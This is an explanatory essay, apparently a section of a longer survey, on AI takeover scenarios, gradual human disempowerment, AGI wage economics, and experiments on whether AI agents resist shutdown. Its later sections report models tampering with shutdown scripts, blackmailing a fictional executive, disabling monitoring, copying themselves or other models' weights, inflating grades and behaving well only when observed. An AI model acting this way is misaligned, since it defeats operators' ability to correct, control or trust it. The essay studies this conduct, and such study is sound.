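Earth has a radius of 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that share of the energy to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and says Arnault would refuse.

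Some of Yudkowsky's readers object that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky's narrower point is that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to spend it on somebody else's goal. Yudkowsky wrote the post to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. He adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

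Yudkowsky and Greenblatt therefore agree that keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. They disagree about whether an AI would have any motive to do it, which depends partly on what it means to care a little about people.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, and still find a better use for every galaxy. The reader compares this to buying fruit: someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion, so a billionth of them is about four galaxies.

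Another reader gives the example of an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But a galaxy can contain a hundred billion stars, so the AI would let everyone die if sparing them meant giving up even one such galaxy. Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however much that amounts to. He thinks people often care in this way, since even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that this may be a quirk of human minds, and that there is little reason to expect it in an AI.

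### Why an AI might care at all

Training might leave an AI with some concern for people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that learning from human writing could make AI systems feel about humanity much as people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People might not go out of their way to create one, but most wouldn't want a harmless one that already existed to die out if saving it took almost no effort or resources. Greenblatt similarly thinks that an AI could come to respect the wishes of beings who already exist, even if its developers made no serious effort to teach it to.

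People have often failed to show this kind of respect themselves, and have driven many species extinct and conquered many peoples. An AI might also care about something that only resembles human welfare. One reader points out that a plush toy can satisfy some of the desire for a pet, and an AI might similarly prefer simple imitations of people to real people. Another argues that if training could reliably produce concern for people, developers could strengthen it and alignment would be fairly easy. But a weak concern could appear by accident without anyone knowing how to strengthen it.

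An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive to trade with someone who did care. If it later met an alien civilisation that valued humanity, it might be able to sell people to that civilisation. It could also engage in *acausal trade*, in which parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. The trading partner might be a distant civilisation, or the people in a parallel history where humanity kept control of AI.

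But aliens might not want what people want. Some might prefer a perfect stored copy of humanity to a living population, and others might want a zoo. An AI that stored scans of people could bargain with many kinds of buyer, and could rebuild the people later if anyone wanted them alive. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered as bad as death, and thinks keeping people alive would take only slightly more resources than storing scans.

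Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on them, although in another reply he says roughly 50%. He gives a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, assuming that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the 35% and the 75% were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But if there were only a 50% chance that the AI cared about acausal trade, the result would fall to about 59%. The motives are also correlated, as Greenblatt accepts, because both are more likely if kindness arises easily in powerful minds.

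One reader who accepts the form of the argument puts the chance that an AI would care even a little about people, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10–15%. That reader thinks an AI aligned well enough to value real people probably wouldn't have taken over.

### Suspicion of being in a simulation

An AI might also spare people because it suspected that someone was testing it. David Matolcsi develops this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. He proposes that if humanity keeps control of AI and becomes immensely rich, people should run many convincing simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. Some of the simulated AIs would take over, and any that then left people free on Earth and committed to doing so permanently would get ten real planets as a reward.

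An AI that had just taken over the real world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spared people, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated. Suppose it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is *p*, and it wants as many planets as possible. It does better on average by sparing people when:

10p > 1 − p

This holds whenever *p* is greater than 1/11, about 9%. The AI would have to commit before it became clever enough to tell the difference. Matolcsi would therefore withhold the reward from any AI that tried to find out before committing.

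Soares doubts that enough such simulators would exist, or that they would reward kindness to people. He suggests that humanity's fate may already be nearly settled. If victory required 75 independent quantum coincidences, each with even odds, only about one parallel history in 4 × 10²² would succeed. With 4 billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, the winners would have about 4 × 10²⁰ stars to share among all the losing histories, or roughly a hundredth of a star for each. Matolcsi believes the odds are far better than that, and adds that the relevant histories might have diverged 200 years ago, when more could still have gone differently.

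Soares also thinks the winners might prefer to keep their planets for themselves. Matolcsi answers that a few people who cared about the losers could supply everything the scheme needs, and he promises to contribute. But he doesn't consider it a reliable defence, and he warns that violence during a takeover could be especially deadly. The scheme also depends on humanity succeeding somewhere, so it gives people no reason to stop working on alignment.

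### Would half of humanity survive?

John-Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt on LessWrong, expects a takeover to kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. He thinks people would fight desperately if AI-run industry began to boil the oceans. They might win, but if they didn't, the AI would have reason to exterminate them. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to stop its factories from killing them afterwards.

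Levin adds that societies often hold up under pressure and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He also compares a takeover to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

His estimates cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. He says this works out at about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if the 63% contains no takeovers, the 29% counts as everyone dying, and an average of half of humanity dies in the 8%:

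(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 89%

The assumption about the 63% matters most because it excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If 20 of those 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the expected share of deaths would be 33/57, or about 58%, not far from Greenblatt's 50%. The 89% therefore depends on Levin being right that AI systems wouldn't take power without killing many people.

His argument about resistance seems strongest when people can still do serious damage. An AI that people couldn't seriously harm wouldn't need to exterminate them, and could force them into shelters before the oceans boiled. Levin thinks people would have to lose all their power almost at once for an AI to be that secure. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as Greenblatt's argument requires, since today's systems often seem confused or erratic when they defy people.

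### Surviving without power

People who survived might live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them. A mature superintelligence would want no work from people, so it would have no such reason to mistreat them. If it set aside even a small share of its resources for them, it could use its abilities to give them as good a life as those resources allowed.

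People who survived an AI takeover would still lose almost everything humanity could have had in the future. If they kept one star and AI systems took the rest of the reachable universe, humanity would have about one part in 4 × 10²⁰. That might be plenty for eight billion people for a very long time, but it would limit how many descendants they could have, how far their minds could develop, and how long their civilisation could last. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe can therefore include a future in which nobody is killed. Matolcsi, who would gladly give up ten planets to save one inhabited Earth, agrees that keeping only Earth would be a huge tragedy if value is counted this way.

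Not everyone cares about distant galaxies, but survivors would also be unable to remove or correct their rulers. If the AI systems lost their slight concern for people or found a better use for Earth, people could do nothing about it. People might also have no say in how they survive. One of Greenblatt's readers suspects that many people, especially religious people who expect their souls to live on, would rather die than become uploads in an alien zoo.

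In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about both the lives of people today and the long-term future. They see no conflict, because holding off from building superintelligence would protect both. Greenblatt is much more hopeful about survival, but he doesn't think his estimates should change what most people do. He thinks the case for preventing a takeover is much the same whether it would kill 25% of people on average or 90%.

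## The view that people could lose their place without any takeover

The takeovers considered so far mostly begin with an AI system that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. People could also lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and follow the rules. AI that could do the work would weaken that need. The result would be a passive loss of control, and the argument doesn't rely on instrumental convergence.

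### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control from implicit control. People exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They have implicit control because institutions can't run without them. A government that wants to shoot protesters needs soldiers who are willing to fire, and a company that treats its staff badly loses some of them to competitors. Nobody designed these dependencies as safeguards, so people might not think to replace them when machines take over the work.

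In the economy, the process would start with ordinary business decisions. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers. As people expect AI to improve, they invest less in skills that may soon be worthless, which makes human workers even less competitive. Wages could rise for a while, because people would be doing the tasks that AI couldn't yet do, and then collapse once AI could do them. People with less to spend would matter less as customers, so companies would shift production toward what governments, other companies and the owners of AI wanted to buy.

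Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could turn out for people. In *relative* disempowerment, people become richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy produces more than ever.

A government that depends on income tax has reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have much less reason to do so. AI could also replace the officials who carry out its policies and the police and soldiers who enforce them, leaving fewer people able to obstruct a bad policy by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted laws too complex for people to understand, citizens could still vote but would know less about what they were voting on.

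Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others. Companies that earned their money without human workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and a government that depended on their taxes would have reason to agree. AI systems that produced most of the news and entertainment could make all this seem normal.

Making every AI system obedient wouldn't stop the process. A manager with a perfectly obedient AI may still tell it to replace the staff because a competitor is doing the same. The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from losing implicit control to losing explicit control. Most pensioners don't work, yet many democracies treat them fairly well because they vote. Votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while officials and soldiers are human and might object if the government ignored an election.

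### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the institutions that gain influence might end up under nobody's control. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, worry more about control by a small group of human owners. They expect AI companies, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots and energy to earn most of the income and have little reason to share it.

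Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern that economists call the *resource curse*. One explanation is that a government funded by oil gets no extra revenue from building schools. Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs some workers and will eventually run out of oil.

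Oil states differ widely in how well they look after their people, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. Oman cut deaths among young children from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's figure fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' spending depends on what they think threatens their hold on power. If they're right, automated police and soldiers would give rulers less reason to spend on their people, because neglecting them would be less dangerous.

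Norway did better than either. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, since Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They also cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, but only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from oil, so its example doesn't show what a democracy would do if it hardly needed its citizens' work.

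Drago and Laine also expect people without capital to lose their main way of getting ahead. Today, even a rich investor has to find talented people and persuade them to work on a project. If the investor could run more copies of an excellent AI instead, a talented person with no money would have nothing to bargain with. The families that were rich when AI replaced labour might then stay rich indefinitely.

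### Wages tied to the price of compute

Both arguments assume that human labour would become much less important to the economy. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what that labour would still be worth. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work, given enough compute. He assumes that people develop AGI and that the supply of compute then grows without limit.

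He separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because the compute that could do it is more useful elsewhere.

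An employer who can rent compute has no reason to pay a person more than the compute would cost. A worker who competes with AI therefore earns:

wage = A × CEU

CEU stands for *compute-equivalent units*, the amount of compute needed for the most compute-intensive work the person can do. A is the price of one unit of compute, which equals what that unit adds to output. People in jobs that aren't automated earn less than this, since employers would automate those jobs if wages rose high enough.

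Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. On the lowest estimate, it would take ten chips to match one worker, so the worker could earn at most $20 an hour. On the highest, it would take 1,000 chips, which would raise the limit to $2,000 an hour, and few employers would automate anything at that price.

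The rent wouldn't stay fixed either. If ten chips could do the job of someone who earns $50 an hour, employers would pay up to $5 an hour for each chip, and the rent would rise until manufacturers caught up with demand. Software might also do a job with far less computation than a brain uses, which would lower the limit on wages.

The same reasoning limits labour's share of income. If Q is the total supply of compute and H is the amount of compute it would take to match the whole workforce, then:

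labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

With four billion workers at 10¹⁷ operations a second each, H is 4 × 10²⁶. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹, which would match only 10,000 of those workers. At that level the formula hardly limits labour's share. The limit would fall to 1% once capacity reached about 4 × 10²⁸, which would take around 25 years if capacity doubled every year. As compute kept growing, labour's share would approach zero.

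If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy nobody would miss them, which is what his title refers to. This also connects his paper to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer or a government that can carry on without the strikers.

### Why a falling share needn't mean falling wages

Labour's share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, so it can shrink while wages grow. If an economy's output rose from 100 to 10,000 and its total wages rose from 60 to 120, labour's share would fall from 60% to 1.2%, but workers would earn twice as much.

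Restrepo argues that total wages wouldn't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If they had been adding less than that to the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But a perfectly competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been adding at least that much. Competition also means their pay matches what they add.

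Better software wouldn't necessarily reduce wages either. If it halved the compute needed for every kind of work, replacing a worker would take half as much compute, but each unit of compute would also produce twice as much. The worker's pay would buy the same amount as before. Workers lose out if the cost of automating their work falls faster than the prices of the things they buy.

The argument about the zone applies only to total wages, so many workers could still lose while others gained. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI-run businesses might outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, but adds that people own the scarce resources and that total income from them, including wages and rents, would still rise. This rise in income would help landlords more than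 tenants.

Wages are below *subsistence* when a full year's pay doesn't cover food, shelter and other necessities. Workers could fall below subsistence without a pay cut if necessities became more expensive. Someone who works 2,000 hours at $20 an hour earns $40,000, which leaves $15,000 to spare if necessities cost $25,000. If data centres and solar farms drove up the price of land and energy until necessities cost $45,000, the same pay would be $5,000 too little.

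Drago and Laine summarise three ways in which Matthew Barnett thinks wages could fall this far. AI could add so many workers that machines and buildings became scarce and labour became cheap. Landowners could take a growing share of income, as they did in many farming societies. And an AI can work for less than it costs to feed a person, the problem that comparative advantage doesn't solve. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and about a two in three chance before 2125.

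Drago and Laine cite modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages eventually plummet as AI automates everything. In another version, AI quickly takes over many tasks but can't do some, and wages drop sharply before rising again. The long-run result therefore depends heavily on whether there is still essential work that AI can't do.

### What people could still sell or own

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for work that machines can never do. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up an object, often take far more computation than those they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this idea to Restrepo's equations. In the resulting model, labour's share of income can settle well above zero if the economy can't grow without some physical task that machines can never do.

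Bara gives an example in which output is the square root of cognitive work multiplied by physical work. Labour's share of income starts at 100%. It falls to 50% when AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and to zero when AI takes over the physical work after about 92 years. These dates aren't forecasts. The example assumes only about 500,000 full-time workers and compute growth of about 22% a year. If compute doubled every year instead, the two drops would come after about 3 and 27 years.

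The example is more useful for showing how much physical workers could gain in the meantime. Suppose half the workforce starts in cognitive work and half in physical work, AI then does 100 times as much cognitive work as people did, and everyone moves to physical jobs. Total wages would be about seven times higher, even though labour's share of income had halved. The gain depends on people such as accountants becoming competent electricians, and it would last only until robots could do the physical work.

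People might also prefer to buy some services from other people. Restrepo doubts that this preference would hold for all of them. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world and was available at any hour. But he thinks people might keep doing hospitality and live performance, because replicating them would take a lot of compute and the economy can grow without automating them.

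Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to keep work whose value comes from status or human connection. They also expect demand for people who check what AI systems have done and take responsibility for it. They worry that this second kind of work could undermine itself. People usually learn to check work by doing simpler versions of it in junior jobs, which AI is likely to take over first. Experts who record their knowledge to train AI systems also help to replace themselves.

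Drago and Laine object that a preference for human services doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for them. Most parents might want a human teacher, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have little reason to fund schools. This objection is strongest if most people have no other income. If they received a good share of the income from AI, they could pay one another to teach, cook and perform.

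Some people would receive such a share because they already own capital. A household with $40,000 in wages and $4,000 a year from investments would still have $44,000 if its wages halved and its investments paid six times as much. A household with the same wages and no investments would lose half its income. Restrepo suggests narrowing this gap with a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

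Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute enough. They cite a history of inequality which found that large reductions had followed total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever a deliberate political choice. They also think governments would rarely extend payments to foreigners, so a person's income could depend mainly on where they were born. Even generous payments wouldn't restore the influence that Kulveit and colleagues think people would lose, since recipients couldn't threaten to stop working if the government cut the payments.

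### Early signs and the speed of change

Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring junior office staff before they dismiss many experienced ones. There are some early signs of this. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that studies had found no effect from AI on overall employment, but some evidence of weaker demand for people starting out in exposed occupations such as writing.

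These data can't show what will happen in the long run, because the early years would look similar under hopeful and gloomy accounts. In one version of Restrepo's model, each worker's pay dips when AI takes over some of their tasks and recovers once they have moved to others, while total wages keep rising. Employment could also stay high until late in the process, as in Binder's account of factory work. Weak hiring is also hard to interpret. Employers may cut junior jobs because they expect more from AI than it can yet do, or because business is poor.

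How abruptly AI displaces workers depends on whether chips or software limit it. If chips are scarce, Restrepo expects AI to take over work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. If chips are plentiful and software is the limit, each advance can replace a group of workers at once, while those whose tasks remain earn unusually high wages until AI can do their work too. A fast takeoff could follow either pattern. If software improved within months but chips stayed scarce, AI might be able to do every job in principle while people kept doing most of them for years. If the new software also needed much less compute, many groups of workers could lose their jobs together.

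Governments would have more time to change taxes and ownership in a slow takeoff, but there might never be a moment alarming enough to make them act. Mass layoffs during a fast takeoff would be hard to ignore, and most officials and soldiers might still be human when they happened. But a government would have little time to respond, and one company or state might gain a decisive strategic advantage before it did. The few owners Drago and Laine worry about could then become even fewer, or a misaligned AI could take over first.

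Critics also question whether AI would keep improving while people lost their place. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption of several gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues'. That progress could be interrupted, because AI companies need investors, customers and reliable electricity, and mass unemployment could threaten all three. Drago and Laine respond that companies could sell to governments, wealthy people and one another once ordinary consumers had little to spend. That might keep the money coming in, but it wouldn't protect data centres from sabotage or stop voters from demanding a halt. A halt is most likely while governments still need people's votes and labour, so a slow loss of influence that nobody resisted early on could be harder to interrupt than a sudden one.

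## Do today's AI systems protect themselves and seek resources?

If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, capable agents should tend to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Researchers have been testing this on real agents since late 2024, and many of those agents did avoid shutdown. In 2026 developers also reported similar behavior that nobody had staged. The reasons are much less clear. An agent might avoid shutdown because it can't finish its task otherwise, or because staying on is one of its final goals. It might also have misread its instructions, or be continuing the kind of story its prompt resembles.

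### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, the American organisation behind the experiment with the maths problems, ran a first version in May 2025. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Claude and Gemini models nearly always let the script run.

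The 79 runs are weak evidence of self-preservation. As Thorstad points out, the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The 7 runs are more puzzling. Palisade later varied the wording in its tests on thirteen models. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced the figure only to 67%, and it fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

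Chin reports about 90% for Grok 4 under the strictest wording. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, so the two accounts may be about different versions of the prompt.

These results fit the earlier condition for resisting shutdown, spV > c + d, where d is the weight an agent gives to obeying its operators. An instruction to comply raises d. A plain instruction was enough to stop GPT-5 from resisting and almost enough for o3, while Grok 4 needed the strongest one. But the inequality only describes what the models did, and nobody has shown that they decide by weighing these quantities.

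The Google DeepMind researchers who examined Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed its resistance to shutdown to conflicting instructions, and the resistance ended once their prompt gave shutdown priority. Thorstad describes two further changes they made to the prompt. In one, they told three leading models how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. In the other, they said the shutdown was happening because the operators were going to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. Each change ended the resistance completely. An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted more after reading the second prompt.

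In October 2025, Palisade responded to criticism that its instructions were ambiguous by presenting new tests. TRT World reports that Grok 4 and o3 still resisted shutdown after Palisade clarified the instructions. Models resisted more often when they were told that they would never run again. Palisade said it had no robust explanation for the resistance.

The two sets of results seem to conflict, because a model that its operators wipe will never run again either, but other differences between the prompts may explain this. The Google DeepMind prompt also gave a legitimate reason for the shutdown and mentioned a better system to take over. An agent that cared only about getting problems solved might accept a replacement that solved them better. "You will never run again" mentions no replacement, and it sounds like a line from a film, so it might lead a model to imitate a threatened machine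 in a film.

Ambiguity probably explains most of the resistance, but it doesn't easily explain the 67% for Grok 4, because that prompt already said what to do if the two instructions conflicted. Palisade suspects that training is partly responsible. Developers train models by rewarding right answers in maths and programming, which may teach the models to get round obstacles, including instructions. If so, a model that evades a shutdown script is working around an obstacle, roughly as it does when a program crashes.

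In December 2025 Palisade also tested a robot, which sometimes resisted shutdown. Instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance but didn't end it. So the behaviour also occurs outside simulated computers, though the evidence covers very few tasks. Thorstad adds that none of the maths runs could have caused significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

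Anthropic tested whether models would harm someone to avoid shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Explicitly telling the models not to blackmail anyone made the threats less common but didn't stop them.

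The setting was highly artificial. The researchers had removed less harmful options, and Anthropic said it had not seen the same behaviour in real use. The inbox also contained a deadline and a guilty secret, like the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on fiction may simply continue the plot. One finding counts against this explanation. According to Chin, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it wrote that this was a test. However, a model playing a part might also write that the scene was real.

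There is better evidence that AI systems persist in the tasks they are given. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers studied blackmail and similar behaviour in March 2026 and traced most of it to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell almost to zero. The researchers also found that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts.

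Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found something similar in OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Chin reports that when o1 had a strongly worded goal, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests. In about 2% of tests, it tried to copy itself after finding messages about its replacement. When Apollo removed the strong wording, o1 tried to disable monitoring in less than 1% of tests.

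In the Google DeepMind tests, one version of the prompt stressed the goal and the other did not. An agent that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted shutdown in both, because shutdown is equally final either way. Resistance fell sharply when the prompt did not stress the goal, which suggests that the models mostly avoided shutdown in order to finish the task. The small amount of resistance that remained could reflect either motive, or chance.

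### What training changed

Anthropic has since trained most of the blackmail out of its models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), as Chin describes it, Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on many examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate in their test fell from 65% to 19%, and the rate for more recent Claude models is at or close to 0% on the original test.

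Machines in science fiction often fight for their lives, and a model might have learned from them how a threatened AI behaves. If training on stories about better-behaved machines helped to reduce blackmail, imitation of fiction was probably part of the cause. But the training also included the safety principles, so the stories may account for only part of the reduction.

A rate near zero is reassuring mainly about situations that resemble the test. Journalists covered the blackmail scenario widely, so newer models may recognise it, and Claude behaved better when it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers also reported that, in tests of agents working independently, models secretly tampered with code, helped a user commit fraud, altered transcripts in ways that would bias later decisions, and encouraged a user to share private information. These examples suggest that training against one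 kind of misconduct can leave others in place. They don't establish Chin's conclusion that the motive behind the blackmail will lead to other misconduct, because helping a user commit fraud does nothing obvious to protect the model or its goal.

Small experiments can also miss rare behaviour. If a model resisted shutdown in 1% of cases, a test with 50 runs would show no resistance about 60% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. Researchers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a company's customers started a million agents a day in situations like the test, the company would see it about 10,000 times a day.

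### Models that protect other models

An agent that sabotages another system's shutdown does not directly help itself survive. Experiments with several agents can therefore help separate self-preservation from other explanations for sabotage.

In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, published tests of seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model had to grade another AI system's work or manage the server that held that system's weights. The model could learn from documents in the test environment that doing the job properly would lead to the other system's shutdown. The prompt neither asked the model to protect the other system nor stressed the importance of the task.

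All seven models sometimes protected the other system anyway, which the researchers call *peer preservation*. Some inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism or moved its weights to another server. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials in which it had a good working history with the other system. Gemini 3 Pro moved the weights in up to 97% of trials. Some models cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the job, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other system deserved an appeal.

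The same tests provide some evidence about self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31% of trials when it knew of another system, but in only 1% when it didn't. A model that strongly valued its own survival should have resisted shutdown in both cases. Some of the written reasoning was about the other system instead. Kahn reports that one reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for staying on was that the other system would be left alone.

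Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The team's list of possible causes includes role-play, patterns in the training data, safety training that has made models see harm too broadly, and a genuine motive to preserve AI systems. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". The test's setting may have encouraged role-play. The imaginary company was called OpenBrain, like the company in *AI 2027*, and a model that had read that scenario in training might have recognised a story about AI systems that conspire against their owners. The team got similar results in software that real businesses use to run agents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved another model's weights, although the story was still invented.

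*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, supports the main finding but not all the numbers. Its team ran each model 50 times for each combination of scenario and working relationship. In most scenarios, models again protected trusted partners more than uncooperative ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup, their results also differed from the ones they had published, possibly because Google had altered the model. So the 99.7% figure may not describe the current version of Gemini 3 Flash. Fifty runs are also too few to measure small differences reliably, because a model with a true rate of 50% would often score anywhere from 36% to 64%.

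The replication team also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test protected people about as much as they protected AI systems. A broad reluctance to harm a colleague explains this better than loyalty among machines. Such reluctance is less sinister than a conspiracy, but a company still can't rely on an agent that falsifies reports to protect others.

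Simple confusion doesn't explain the behaviour well either. Another AI model classified the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and found that in 99% of the runs where Kimi misbehaved, the reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect others more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

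The effect of greater ability varied between experiments. In Palisade's maths test, the most capable models resisted most. In the Qwen3.5 family, whose models range in size from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to protect others more. The replication team suggests that small models may generalise their safety training less well or be worse at noticing that they are being tested.

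One result from the replication gives some support to Chin's worry about other outlets. The team tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three successive stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of misconduct barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1. But the rate for moving weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate for behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that tracked only the rate for moving weights would have thought the training had worked. This is a single small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

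### Sabotage by agents with nothing else to do

In most of these experiments the agents had a task, so persistence at it could partly explain their behavior. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford instead told groups of agents only to examine their surroundings, in which one agent was due for shutdown. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 38.3% of runs, against 8.4% in control runs. In etailment's account, the 38.3% refers to the shutdown of a partner, whereas the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) describes agents sabotaging their own shutdown and speaking of murder.

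Sabotage became more common as the researchers added agents or made the shutdown look more final. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced sabotage considerably. It was also less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and when an instruction forbade interference, though some agents still interfered. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped sabotage almost completely, but it returned when the task itself would trigger the shutdown.

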